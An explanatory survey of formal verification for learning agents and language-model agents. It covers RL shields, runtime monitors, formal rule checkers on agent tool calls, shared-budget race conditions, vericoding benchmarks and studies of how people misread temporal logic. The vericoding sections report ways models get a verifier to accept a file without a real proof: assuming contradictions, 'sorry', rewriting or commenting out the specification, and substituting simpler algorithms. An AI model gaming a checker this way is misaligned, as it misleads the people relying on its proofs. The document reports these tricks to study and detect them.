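The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, but from 94 it could reach 100 and break the rule. A closed valve must also stay closed while up to 3 litres flow out, so when the tank runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Both limits follow from the rule and the flow rates, and nobody set them by hand.

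Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent always has a permitted action, whatever the tank does next, because every state in the winning region has one. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction. The safety guarantee depends on the abstraction being correct. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow.

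In one of their experiments, a small neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The car moved 3 pixels per step, and the shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. The car never crashed with the shield on, but was still crashing at the end of the simulation without it. The network also learned faster with the shield. However, the shield has to stay on after training, because it may replace a bad choice with a good one and still let the network collect the reward, so the network never learns to avoid the bad choice.

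### Checking the model while the system runs

A car's speed and position vary continuously, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) starts from a model that combines a list of permitted control choices with differential equations for the motion. A theorem prover checks a proof that the car stays safe if the controller makes only permitted choices and the car moves as the equations predict. The tool ModelPlex then derives two tests from the proven model. The *controller monitor* checks that the learned controller's proposed action is among the permitted choices. The *model monitor* checks that the equations allow the latest change in the car's state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes this as finishing the proof at runtime, with measured values in place of the variables.

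*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates the method with a controller that can only accelerate or brake. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and chooses each second whether to accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². If it accelerates, it covers 21 metres in the next second and reaches 22 m/s, and it then needs 22²/(2 × 5) = 48.4 metres to stop. The controller monitor therefore permits acceleration only if the obstacle is more than 69.4 metres away.

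Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². At 70 metres the monitor permits acceleration. A second later the obstacle is 49 metres away and the car needs 60.5 metres to stop. After one second of braking, its speed is 18 m/s instead of the predicted 17. The model monitor correctly reports the mismatch, but the car will still hit the obstacle.

When the model monitor detects a mismatch, Fulton and Platzer's agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn its way back to conditions that the model describes. They tested several versions in a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and found that the monitored agents kept the performance benefits of learning. But the attempt to return comes with no guarantee, and their follow-up paper, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), acknowledges that no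 existing method guaranteed safety once the model's assumptions failed.

Their remedy is to start with several models, permit only actions safe under all of them, and discard any model that observations contradict. If the set includes both braking rates, the car needs 81.5 metres before it may accelerate. One second of braking on a dry road rules out the weaker rate and brings the requirement back to 69.4 metres. The method still fails if every model in the set is wrong. The car must also always have at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models, which is harder to ensure with a more cautious set.

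### Rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling *tools*, functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". Each call has a name and definite arguments, so ordinary code can check it against a formal rule before running it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop assistant that has to identify a customer before opening an order. The formal version of this rule requires that an earlier call successfully identified the user and that the shop's records list that user as the order's owner.

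Their system, Agent-C, adds the proposed call to the trace so far and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, the language model has to generate a different call, and after a fixed number of failures the system returns an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules and Agent-C adds a call to it, the longer trace satisfies them too.

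*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks a whole plan before the agent calls any tool. A language model writes the plan, including its branches, in a small formal language. The verifier Dafny then checks that every call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If a check fails, the model repairs the plan, with up to eight retries. A monitor still checks each call as the agent works, because some plans never pass and the agent may not follow a plan that passed.

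Both groups used simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. He and colleagues added 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a set of longer jobs involving files, documents and a command line. In the table, "success" means the agent completed the task without breaking any rule.

| Study | Model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Success, no checks | Success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
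| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shop | 7.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 30.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Shop | 62.3% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Airline | 18.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Shop | 12.3% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| He and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Toolathlon | 44.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
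| He and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Toolathlon | 44.2% | 4.7% | 9.3% |

With the checks on, the agents broke no rules in any row. For SOTERIA, this shows little more than that the monitor worked, since He and colleagues counted violations of the same formulas that the monitor enforces. Breaking a rule that nobody had written down would not have counted as a violation. While auditing the results, they also corrected some formulas and added missing ones.

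Blocking actions need not lower the success rate, because an agent that learns why a call failed can often find a permitted way to do the same thing. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with verified plans but no monitor completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% without a violation. With the monitor, it still completed 62%, all without violations.

The checks don't always help this much. Without them, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 13 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks but broke rules in 8 of them. With SOTERIA, it finished 8, all within the rules. In Kamath and colleagues' airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec, a rule checker without formal guarantees, had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but the agent broke a rule in about a fifth of the tasks with AgentSpec.

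### Two agents with one budget

Kamath and colleagues' guarantee assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. Two agents that share a budget break this assumption when they book in parallel, an error that a model checker would catch. Suppose a flight agent and a hotel agent share the £500 budget and have spent £300. Before either makes another payment, each tests whether a £150 purchase fits the budget. Both tests pass, both agents pay, and the user has spent £600. The budget proof doesn't rule this out, because it treats the test and the payment as a single step.

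The violation may not even appear in the records. If each agent calculates 300 + 150 and writes down the result, "spent" ends up at 450. The formula "always (spent ≤ 500)" is then true of the variable, although £600 has left the account. *S-Bus* (2026), which studies agents that share data, defines a *structural race condition* as two agents reading the same version of some data and both committing changes based on it, without reading it again after the first change.

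To prevent this, the rule has to count money that an agent has committed but not yet paid:

always (spent + reserved ≤ 500)

Both variables cover both agents. The mechanism needs three operations, and each has to run as one step that no other operation can interrupt.

- *Reserve.* If spent + reserved + price ≤ 500, add the price to reserved. Otherwise refuse the purchase.
- *Settle.* After the payment, subtract the price from reserved and add the amount paid to spent. The payment must not exceed the price.
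- *Release.* If the purchase definitely didn't happen, subtract the price from reserved.

The new rule is an invariant. It holds at the start, when both variables are 0. The test in the first operation preserves it, and the other two operations can't increase the sum. Since reserved is never negative, spent can't exceed 500 either. In the example, the flight agent's reservation brings the sum to 450. The hotel agent's request would bring it to 600, so the mechanism rejects it before anyone pays.

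The case is harder when the connection fails just after an agent sends a payment and nobody knows whether the payment went through. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs such agents, releases a reserved amount only if the operation definitely never started. If the outcome remains unclear, it charges the maximum. For the traveller, this could tie up £150 for a ticket that nobody bought, but releasing the money could let total spending exceed £500.

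Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the race with three agents that shared a cap of 60 units for calls to a language model, where each call used 23. When the agents checked the total first and recorded their usage only after the call, all three passed the check and together used 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials, and in none when the agents used a locked reservation. Khan wrote the code to show the race and ran it under nearly deterministic conditions, so the 30 trials provide little more evidence than one would. Khan's catalogue of public reports about agent software is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice, since 11 of its 110 entries involve the same pattern.

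Reservations can also block calls that the budget would cover. Khan's agents shared 60 units and reserved a cautious 31 per call, so only one of them could run, although two calls would have used just 46. Another solution is to divide the budget in advance, as Khan did in the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that tries to use the same share twice. But each agent's share was only 20 units, less than any of them had to reserve, so none of them ran. Likewise, if the two travel agents split the remaining £200 equally, neither could make a £150 purchase that the user can afford.

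### Refusing actions and completing tasks

A shield checks only the actions that pass through it. If the hotel adds breakfast to the user's card at checkout, the shield never checks that charge against the budget, and the program's spending total is too low from then on.

Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that the agent always has a permitted move also guarantees less for a travel agent than for a water tank, because a travel agent can always do nothing without breaking the budget rule. Suppose the agent spends £430 on a non-refundable flight, and even the cheapest room, at £90, would exceed the budget. The shield blocks every room, and the user has a flight but nowhere to sleep. A shield that looks ahead could have blocked the flight if the rule required the agent to keep enough money for a room. But it would need a model of room prices, which could turn out to be wrong if prices rose after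 the agent bought the flight.

Other rules require an action. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to confirm each file write by reading the file back. A monitor can refuse to accept the task as finished until the agent does this, but it can't make the agent do it. SOTERIA's plan check rejects a plan if any path to successful completion omits the required read. However, the agent still chooses its own calls, and the check assumes that the tools work as described.

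Many failures come from actions the agent never takes. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models five times each on 285 tasks with procedural rules. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent had left out a call that a rule required or that an ordering rule referred to. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which simulates business software, included 2,640 trials of tasks with explicit prohibitions. The agents broke a prohibition in 232 of these trials (8.8%). Most of the failures came from other task requirements, so most of the failed tasks would still have failed even if a perfect shield had blocked every forbidden action.

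## What proofs cost, and how language models have changed the cost

The proof of the budget rule takes half a page because the purchase routine has only three lines. Most useful software has thousands or millions of lines, and for decades the expense of proving anything about it confined formal verification to a small number of critical systems. The expense has four parts:

- *Writing the specification.* Someone has to decide what the system must do and put it in exact language.
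- *Finding the proof.* A person, a solver or a language model has to work out an argument that the checker accepts.
- *Repairing the proof.* When the program, the specification or the tools change, the old argument may no longer work.
- *Reviewing the result.* The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one and that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption.

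Language models have made it much cheaper to find proofs, which used to take most of the time.

### Why proofs are hard to find

Checking every case becomes impractical as systems grow, because each added parallel process multiplies the number of combined states, and each ReLU unit in a neural network can double the number of cases.

An invariant avoids the search, but someone has to invent it. For example, the purchase routine with the variable "left" needed "spent + left = 500 and left ≥ 0" instead of the more obvious "spent ≤ 500". A solver can often reject a bad guess quickly, but there is no general method for finding a good one.

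Nor could anyone write a program that settles every case. Alan Turing published an argument in 1936 that carries over to the budget rule. Suppose a program called Judge reads the code of any agent and always reports correctly whether that agent will ever overspend. A programmer then writes an agent called Rebel, which works like this:

1. Rebel runs Judge on Rebel's own code.
2. If Judge reports that Rebel will overspend, Rebel buys nothing and stops.
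3. If Judge reports that Rebel will never overspend, Rebel spends £600.

Judge is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. The same is true of almost any question about what programs do, and computer scientists call such questions *undecidable*.

This means that every automatic tool will sometimes stop without an answer, run for ever or need help, although it doesn't put any particular program beyond proof. Checking a finished proof is much easier, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a listed rule. A language model can therefore guess at proofs as often as its budget allows. A wrong guess wastes time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted as long as the checker is correct.

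### What proofs cost before language models

The usual benchmark for the effort of proof is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and hardware) whose developers proved that its C code meets its specification. *We have proof automation now* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog ImperialViolet, reports from the developers' retrospective that the proof took about 10 times as long as design and implementation, even though the project was big enough for them to become good at it. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, a payment module that takes a month to design and write would take about 10 months to verify.

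Proofs for smaller systems also took a lot of work. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project in which experts needed 9 to 12 months to write the proof for one key-value store, a simple kind of database. People also spend time trying to prove statements that turn out to be false, and the blogger at ImperialViolet describes discovering this after many hours of work.

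More costs follow once the proof is finished. Suppose the programmer adds refunds to the "left" version of the purchase routine. A refund subtracts the money from spent, but the programmer forgets to add it back to left. The budget rule is still true, because a refund can only lower the total. The old proof fails, though, because spent + left is no longer 500 after a refund. To repair it, the programmer can weaken the invariant to

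spent + left ≤ 500 and left ≥ 0

A purchase leaves the sum unchanged and a refund lowers it. Since left is never negative, spent still can't exceed 500.

The repaired proof is valid, but the program has a bug that prevents the agent from spending the refunded money. The broken proof was a sign of that bug, and anyone who just asks a tool to make the proof pass again will miss it.

Proofs can also break when the program hasn't changed. The solver behind a verifier such as Dafny searches by rules of thumb. After an upgrade, the solver may search in a different order and run out of time on a condition it used to settle in a second. Someone then has to add intermediate steps so that the new version can find the answer. The seL4 developers used the term *proof engineering* for organising proofs so that changes to the code require less repair. This matters a great deal in a large project, because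 one revised function can invalidate proofs throughout the code, as *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### How a language model writes a program with its proof

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word *vericoding* for generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their procedure is a loop:

1. The language model receives the specification, with gaps where the code and the proof should go.
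2. It fills the gaps.
3. A script looks for known ways of cheating, and the verifier checks the completed file.
4. If either one reports a problem, the model receives the error messages and tries again, with five attempts in total on most tasks.

Suppose the specification requires a function that takes a list of prices and a non-negative limit, and returns a selection of prices whose total is within the limit. The model writes a loop that selects each price if it still fits. Dafny reports that it can't prove "total ≤ limit" at the end, because it can use only what the loop's invariant states about a variable that the loop changes. The model adds "total ≤ limit" as an invariant, and the second attempt passes. A function that always selects nothing also meets this specification, and would have passed at the first attempt.

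A model can also get a file accepted without proving anything. Verification languages let programmers temporarily assume a condition, and a model that assumes a contradiction can derive any conclusion from it. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. If the model can edit the specification, it can replace the conditions with "true". Bursuc and colleagues checked for tricks like these. They also anticipated one that never occurred, in which the model opens a comment in one gap and closes it in a later one, commenting out the specification in between.

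### The vericoding benchmark and AlgoVeri

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. They reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A task counted as solved if at least one of nine language models solved it, so no single model did that well. The rates cover only about 2,200 to 2,400 tasks per language. The researchers excluded tasks that failed quality checks, and they reported 4,006 Lean tasks separately because their specifications were weaker.

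*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 77 textbook algorithms, each with an equivalent specification in all three languages. After the verifier accepted a program, a second language model judged whether the program used the requested algorithm.

| Language | Vericoding benchmark: at least one of nine models | Vericoding benchmark: best single model | AlgoVeri: Gemini 3 Flash, accepted by verifier | AlgoVeri: Gemini 3 Flash, also accepted by judge |
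|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% | 55.8% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 44.2% | 30.9% | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 7.8% |

The AlgoVeri scores are lower even though Gemini 3 Flash was a newer model and had 15 rounds of repair. Zhao and colleagues argue that many basic tasks had inflated the earlier rates. Their own tasks include red-black trees, which keep data sorted and stay balanced by colouring each node red or black. Proving that one rearrangement keeps the data in order involves only a few nodes, but proving that a whole insertion is correct involves the entire tree, because every path from top to bottom must still contain the same number of black nodes.

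The judge accounts for another part of the gap. In Dafny, it reduced Gemini's total from 43 programs to 31. Some of the rejected programs contained cheats, such as assuming a contradiction. Others met the specification with a simpler algorithm, so they were correct but possibly too slow to use.

Dafny was the easiest language for models in both studies. Its solver fills in many steps automatically, and its ordinary whole numbers have no upper limit. Verus checks Rust programs, which store numbers in a fixed amount of memory, so models must also prove that `spent + price` never becomes too large to store. Zhao and colleagues found that models working in Verus often struggled to write code that the verifier could parse. In Lean, models have to supply more steps themselves, and they sometimes cited lemmas that don't exist. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models do worse in Lean because most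 of their Lean training is in mathematics.

### Later results

Both sets of scores are out of date. Agarwal and colleagues reported in May 2026 that their system solved 65 of the 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Dafny, more than twice Gemini's 31. It also solved 176 of the 189 tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark of mostly single functions.

In August, *P³* (2026) reported solving up to 48.1% of the AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. This counts every program that Lean accepted, so the fairest comparison is GPT-5.3 Codex's 23.4% in AlgoVeri, before the judge rejected half of its programs. Its method has the model plan the program and the proof together. But an ordinary agent with access to Lean's tools solved 39.0%, so most of the improvement came from better models and tools. *P³* also reports that agents sometimes met the specifications with impractical programs, such as ones that take exponential time.

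The highest claimed scores come from a company, Logical Intelligence (2026), which announced that its agent Aleph had scored 100% on VERINA and 94% on VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 proof tasks from Lean projects. According to its press release, VERINA's creators confirmed the perfect score. But even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee that all 189 programs are correct, because a specification can itself be wrong. According to Zhao and colleagues, another company, Harmonic, reported in 2025 that 10% of VERINA's specifications contained errors. Unless these have since been corrected, about 19 of the programs may have been proved to meet faulty specifications.

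Other Lean results are much lower. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a specialised prover completed 54.0% of the correctness proofs for programs it was given on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 problems. General-purpose frontier models completed at most 23.6%.

### Larger projects in 2026

Benchmarks of single functions are weak evidence about whole systems, where the parts have to work together. Agarwal and colleagues tested their system, IDS, on key-value stores that keep copies of the data on several computers. One rule for such stores is "read your writes". If a client adds 1 to a counter and then reads it, the answer must include that addition, whichever copy supplies it and however long messages take to arrive.

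IDS writes the code and the proof together, a piece at a time, in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly called Coq). It leaves marked gaps for the pieces it hasn't written yet, and Rocq checks that everything else fits together. A bad design can therefore fail before the model has spent hours on its proof. If one approach stalls, a second agent reads a summary of the failure and proposes either a helper lemma or a new design.

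IDS completed the task for all seven specifications in the test, at an average of $106 and 6.8 hours each. With the same prompt and budget, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code each completed it for two. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that IDS is roughly 200 times faster than experts. That comparison excludes the time spent writing the specifications, which IDS doesn't do. One specification was already published, and the researchers developed the other six with an expert in formal verification and distributed systems.

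The ImperialViolet blog describes a more ordinary project, writing a Lean program that decompresses files in the common Zstandard format. Part of the format uses a table of states. Each state stands for a symbol and gives the number of bits to read and a starting number to add to their value. The sum is the next state. Any symbol may follow any other, so for each symbol, every state in the table must be reachable from exactly one of that symbol's states. In an example with states numbered 0 to 15, symbol B has five states. They lead to 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, which covers the whole table without overlap.

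Ordinary tests can check the three sample tables in the format's documentation, while a theorem can cover every table the program could build. Several language models proved such a theorem and three simpler properties in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of the quota of a $20-a-month subscription. They had to rewrite some of the table-building code first, because its style made proofs difficult. The blogger who reported this confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs but didn't publish the code, so the figures depend on one person's account. The theorem covers only the tables. The project that inspired this one, lean-zip, includes a compressor and a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original.

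By far the largest proof of the year was in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the company's model Claude took 11 days to write a version of that proof in Lean. The Lean version has about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude generated about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) to write it, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

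Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project in which people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities. Dozens of copies of Claude wrote the other statements and the proofs, building on Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and on two earlier projects. Before working on a statement, they usually had other copies check whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. A shared graph recorded which theorems depended on which, and earlier attempts without it had failed because the agents lost track of the project. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, described a person who kept track of the project as a "project manager".

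Lean accepted the final theorem with no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and ran the comparison himself. He reports in *FLT* (2026), on the Xena blog, that it "checks out". Anyone who trusts Lean therefore needs to review only the one-line statement, because a gap anywhere in the 29,500 theorems would have left the final one unproved.

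Anthropic doesn't say how much money it spent. Buzzard received £1 million for five years of work, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. His project also has other aims, including adding to Mathlib and producing a document that helps people explore the modern proof. On a 96-core machine, Anthropic's code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of it wouldn't be accepted into Mathlib in its present form. Keeping the code working as Lean changes could therefore be expensive, even if a language model does the repairs.

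### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to specify because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries. Software rarely has a specification so short and widely agreed on. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications and machines do the rest, which would make specification the main human work.

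Their own results suggest this cost is substantial. When they inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications badly translated from another language, so roughly a quarter of the sampled proofs established something other than what the original task intended. Vero had similar problems, although Ye and colleagues had reviewed every specification by hand. Agents in their benchmark can submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that the supplied code violates it, and these proofs revealed several errors the reviewers had missed.

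Still, none of this shows how people would divide their time between specification and proof in a real project. Most of the benchmarks supply a finished specification, so they can show that proofs now take less work, but not how long the specification took to write. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* identifies only CLEVER and VERINA as covering the whole process in Lean, from a description in ordinary language to a program with a proof.

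Finding proofs is also still hard for larger programs. Vero contains 43 software projects in Lean, each made of several modules, and gives agents 90 minutes to write the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. Ten of the projects were not finished by any agent, even in a version of the test that supplied the code.

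The unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing invariants. A small example is the condition "spent + reserved ≤ 500" for the budget that two agents share. Every proof that relies on such an invariant will fail until the agent writing the proofs finds it. Nine of GPT-5.5's 16 unfinished projects still had more than ten specifications left to prove. A longer time limit might have helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 more, since they were still writing proofs when time ran out, while GPT-5.5's progress had levelled off.

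Machine-written proofs aren't much shorter than human-written ones relative to the code, either. After 90 minutes, GPT-5.5 had written a median of 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof per project, not far from seL4's ratio of more than 20 to 1. In five cases, agents made the proof easier by replacing a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. They proved all 250 specifications in those cases, but only 201 when they had to use the original code.

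Concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time, are also difficult to verify. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed proofs from existing concurrent programs in Verus and asked four coding agents to restore them. The researchers call this proof repair, though the programs hadn't changed. The agents succeeded in 75–85% of tasks when one proof or a few closely related ones were missing, and in 29–47% when all the selected proofs in a module were missing. A different model later solved five of the seven smaller tasks that all four agents had failed, but only one of the seven unsolved modules.

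Proof is therefore no longer the bottleneck for single functions with clear specifications, where it may now take minutes and cost very little. For larger or concurrent systems, people may write a good specification and still not get a proof. If they do get one, they have to review what it establishes. Vero has 2,705 specifications, an average of 63 per project, and a user would have to read and understand all of a project's specifications to know what it guarantees when fully verified.

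## Whether people can state and check what they want

A proof is useful only to someone who understands the statement it proves. With the travel agent, the user has to know what kind of trip they want, someone has to write that down in a formal language, and someone has to judge whether the formula expresses what the user wants. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), for example, describes a method for users who know what they want and can judge example runs, but can't write temporal logic.

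Researchers have tested how well people check and write formulas. There is much less evidence about how well people know what they want.

### Checking a formula

People who use temporal logic to describe a robot's learned behaviour often claim that humans can easily interpret the formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None reported asking anyone except its own authors to interpret the formulas.

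Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran a test with 62 adults. They used signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that vary over time, such as a robot's position. Participants saw a map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, and a formula that limited how the blue player could move. Blue wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

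- The formula is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
- The formula is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- The formula is invalid, because blue can meet it and still lose.

Some participants were volunteers from the general public, and others came from formal methods research groups. They all received an explanation of the game and the notation, did practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 formulas. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

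On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%. But half the formulas were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants didn't know that half were valid. They also lost the point if they called a formula invalid for the wrong reason, so the 45% may understate how well they could tell valid formulas from invalid ones.

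Participants were usually right about the valid formulas but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. This bias towards approval matters because a check is supposed to catch the formulas that allow a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. That plan shows that the formula permits a win, but not that it rules out every losing plan, as a valid formula must.

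Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score a little higher (the correlation was 0.28). The 13 who described themselves as familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

Some of the formulas appeared as indented English text or as decision trees instead of symbols. Participants preferred the text, but neither format made them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only cause of their errors.

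### A formula that allows a losing run

Hurley and colleagues followed up this experiment with a simpler game. The blue player wins by reaching a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of a red player. Hurley and colleagues mention a formula that would have made their task too easy:

eventually (distance from goal = 0) and always (distance from hostile > 2)

This seems to describe winning. But suppose blue starts five squares from the goal and the only red player stands in a distant corner.

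1. For 26 steps, blue moves back and forth between its starting square and a neighbouring one. It ends up where it started.
2. Blue then walks to the goal in five steps and arrives at step 31.

Blue reached the goal and was never near the red player, so the run meets both halves of the formula. Blue still loses because reaching the goal took 31 steps. Changing the first half to "eventually, within 30 steps" would exclude this run.

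Hurley and colleagues were only illustrating a style of formula, and the formulas in their test stated time intervals. Still, a reader could easily miss the problem, because it's natural to imagine that the blue player is trying to win. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught. If the formula made that impossible, the participant considered whether the robot could still reach the goal too late.

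The test formulas were also harder to read because they used grid coordinates instead of distances. Participants had to work out from the map which squares were dangerous.

Hurley and colleagues tested whether constructing example runs would make people better at judging whether a formula is valid. A control group only answered "valid" or "invalid" for each formula. Two other groups had to produce three winning runs that met the formula before answering "valid", or one losing run that met it before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any run that didn't meet the formula.

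The control group was right 62% of the time. The group that constructed runs without feedback scored 66%, and the group that did so with feedback scored 67%. These differences were not statistically significant, although constructing runs roughly doubled the time people took. Overall accuracy was 65%, better than the 50% expected from guessing, but this leaves out eight people whom the researchers judged to have given up, so a figure for everyone might be lower.

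Without feedback, 34% of the runs people supplied didn't meet the formula. But when people wrongly approved an invalid formula, the winning runs they supplied usually did meet it. They understood the formula well enough to construct runs it allowed, but they didn't find a losing run that it also allowed.

This experiment found no significant bias towards approval, so the bias is less certain than the low accuracy. Siu and colleagues do report signs of a similar bias in an earlier study of the specification language Z and in data from the surveys of temporal logic described below. The experiment also found no significant effect of expertise, but only seven participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods.

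### Writing a formula

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand temporal logic. A talk about using the logic to plan robot movements prompted the study. The speaker made a mistake in explaining the logic, and only two audience members, both researchers at Brown University, noticed.

In one study, people translated English sentences into temporal logic formulas and formulas into English. After a preliminary round with 90 students, the participants were 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud. In a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 further answers. They tested beginners on standard temporal logic and more experienced people on a version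 for runs that end.

| Group | Survey | Errors when writing formulas | Errors when describing formulas in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | Original | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | Original | 28% | 15% |
| Logic students, 2022 | Original | 47% | 24% |
| Beginners with a textbook only, 2022 | Follow-up | 66% | 48% |
| Beginners after a lecture, 2022 | Follow-up | 63% | 39% |
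| Students on a specialist course, 2023 | Follow-up | 21% | 16% |
| Students on a specialist course, 2024 | Follow-up | 25% | 16% |
| Respondents from a research symposium, 2023 | Follow-up | 34% | 20% |

The questions varied between groups, so small differences between rows don't mean much. But every group made more errors when writing formulas than when describing them.

People who can describe a formula correctly may still fail to check it properly, because checking requires working out what the formula allows in a particular situation as well as knowing what its parts mean. For example, someone could accurately translate the formula from the game as "blue eventually reaches the goal and always keeps its distance from red" without noticing that it allows blue to arrive at step 31.

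The next table shows the most common errors that Greenman and colleagues found in written formulas, with examples adapted to the travel agent. Some answers contained more than one error.

| Error | Example | Students, 2021 (285 answers) | Researchers (58 answers) | Students, 2022 (55 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or unnecessary "always" | "spent ≤ 500" instead of "always (spent ≤ 500)" | 47 | 7 | 10 |
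| Other conditions that the writer assumed but didn't state | Allowing two charges when the user wants one | 30 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong or extra temporal operator | "(always searching) until booked" instead of "searching until booked" | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Right condition, wrong moment | "hold and pay" instead of "hold, and pay in the next state" | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Missing or unnecessary "eventually" | "booked" instead of "eventually booked" | 10 | 0 | 3 |

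A missing "always" can make a rule almost worthless. A formula with no temporal operator applies only to the first state, when the agent has spent nothing. If the programmer writes just "spent ≤ 500", a verifier would easily prove the formula, even though the agent could spend £5,000 later.

"Until" causes problems because its formal meaning differs from its everyday one. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". A parent who says this to a child probably doesn't mind if the child does no homework and eats no cookie. But in temporal logic, "x until y" also requires y to happen eventually, so a child who never does the homework breaks the rule. In the original surveys, about half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 overlooked this requirement. Some people also wrongly assume that x has to stop when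 y happens, which would force the child to eat a cookie as soon as the homework was done.

Even experienced people can get a short sentence wrong. One survey question asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. For the travel agent, the equivalent rule is that the agent charges the user's card exactly once. One of the researchers gave an answer that would become:

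eventually (charged and next (always (not charged)))

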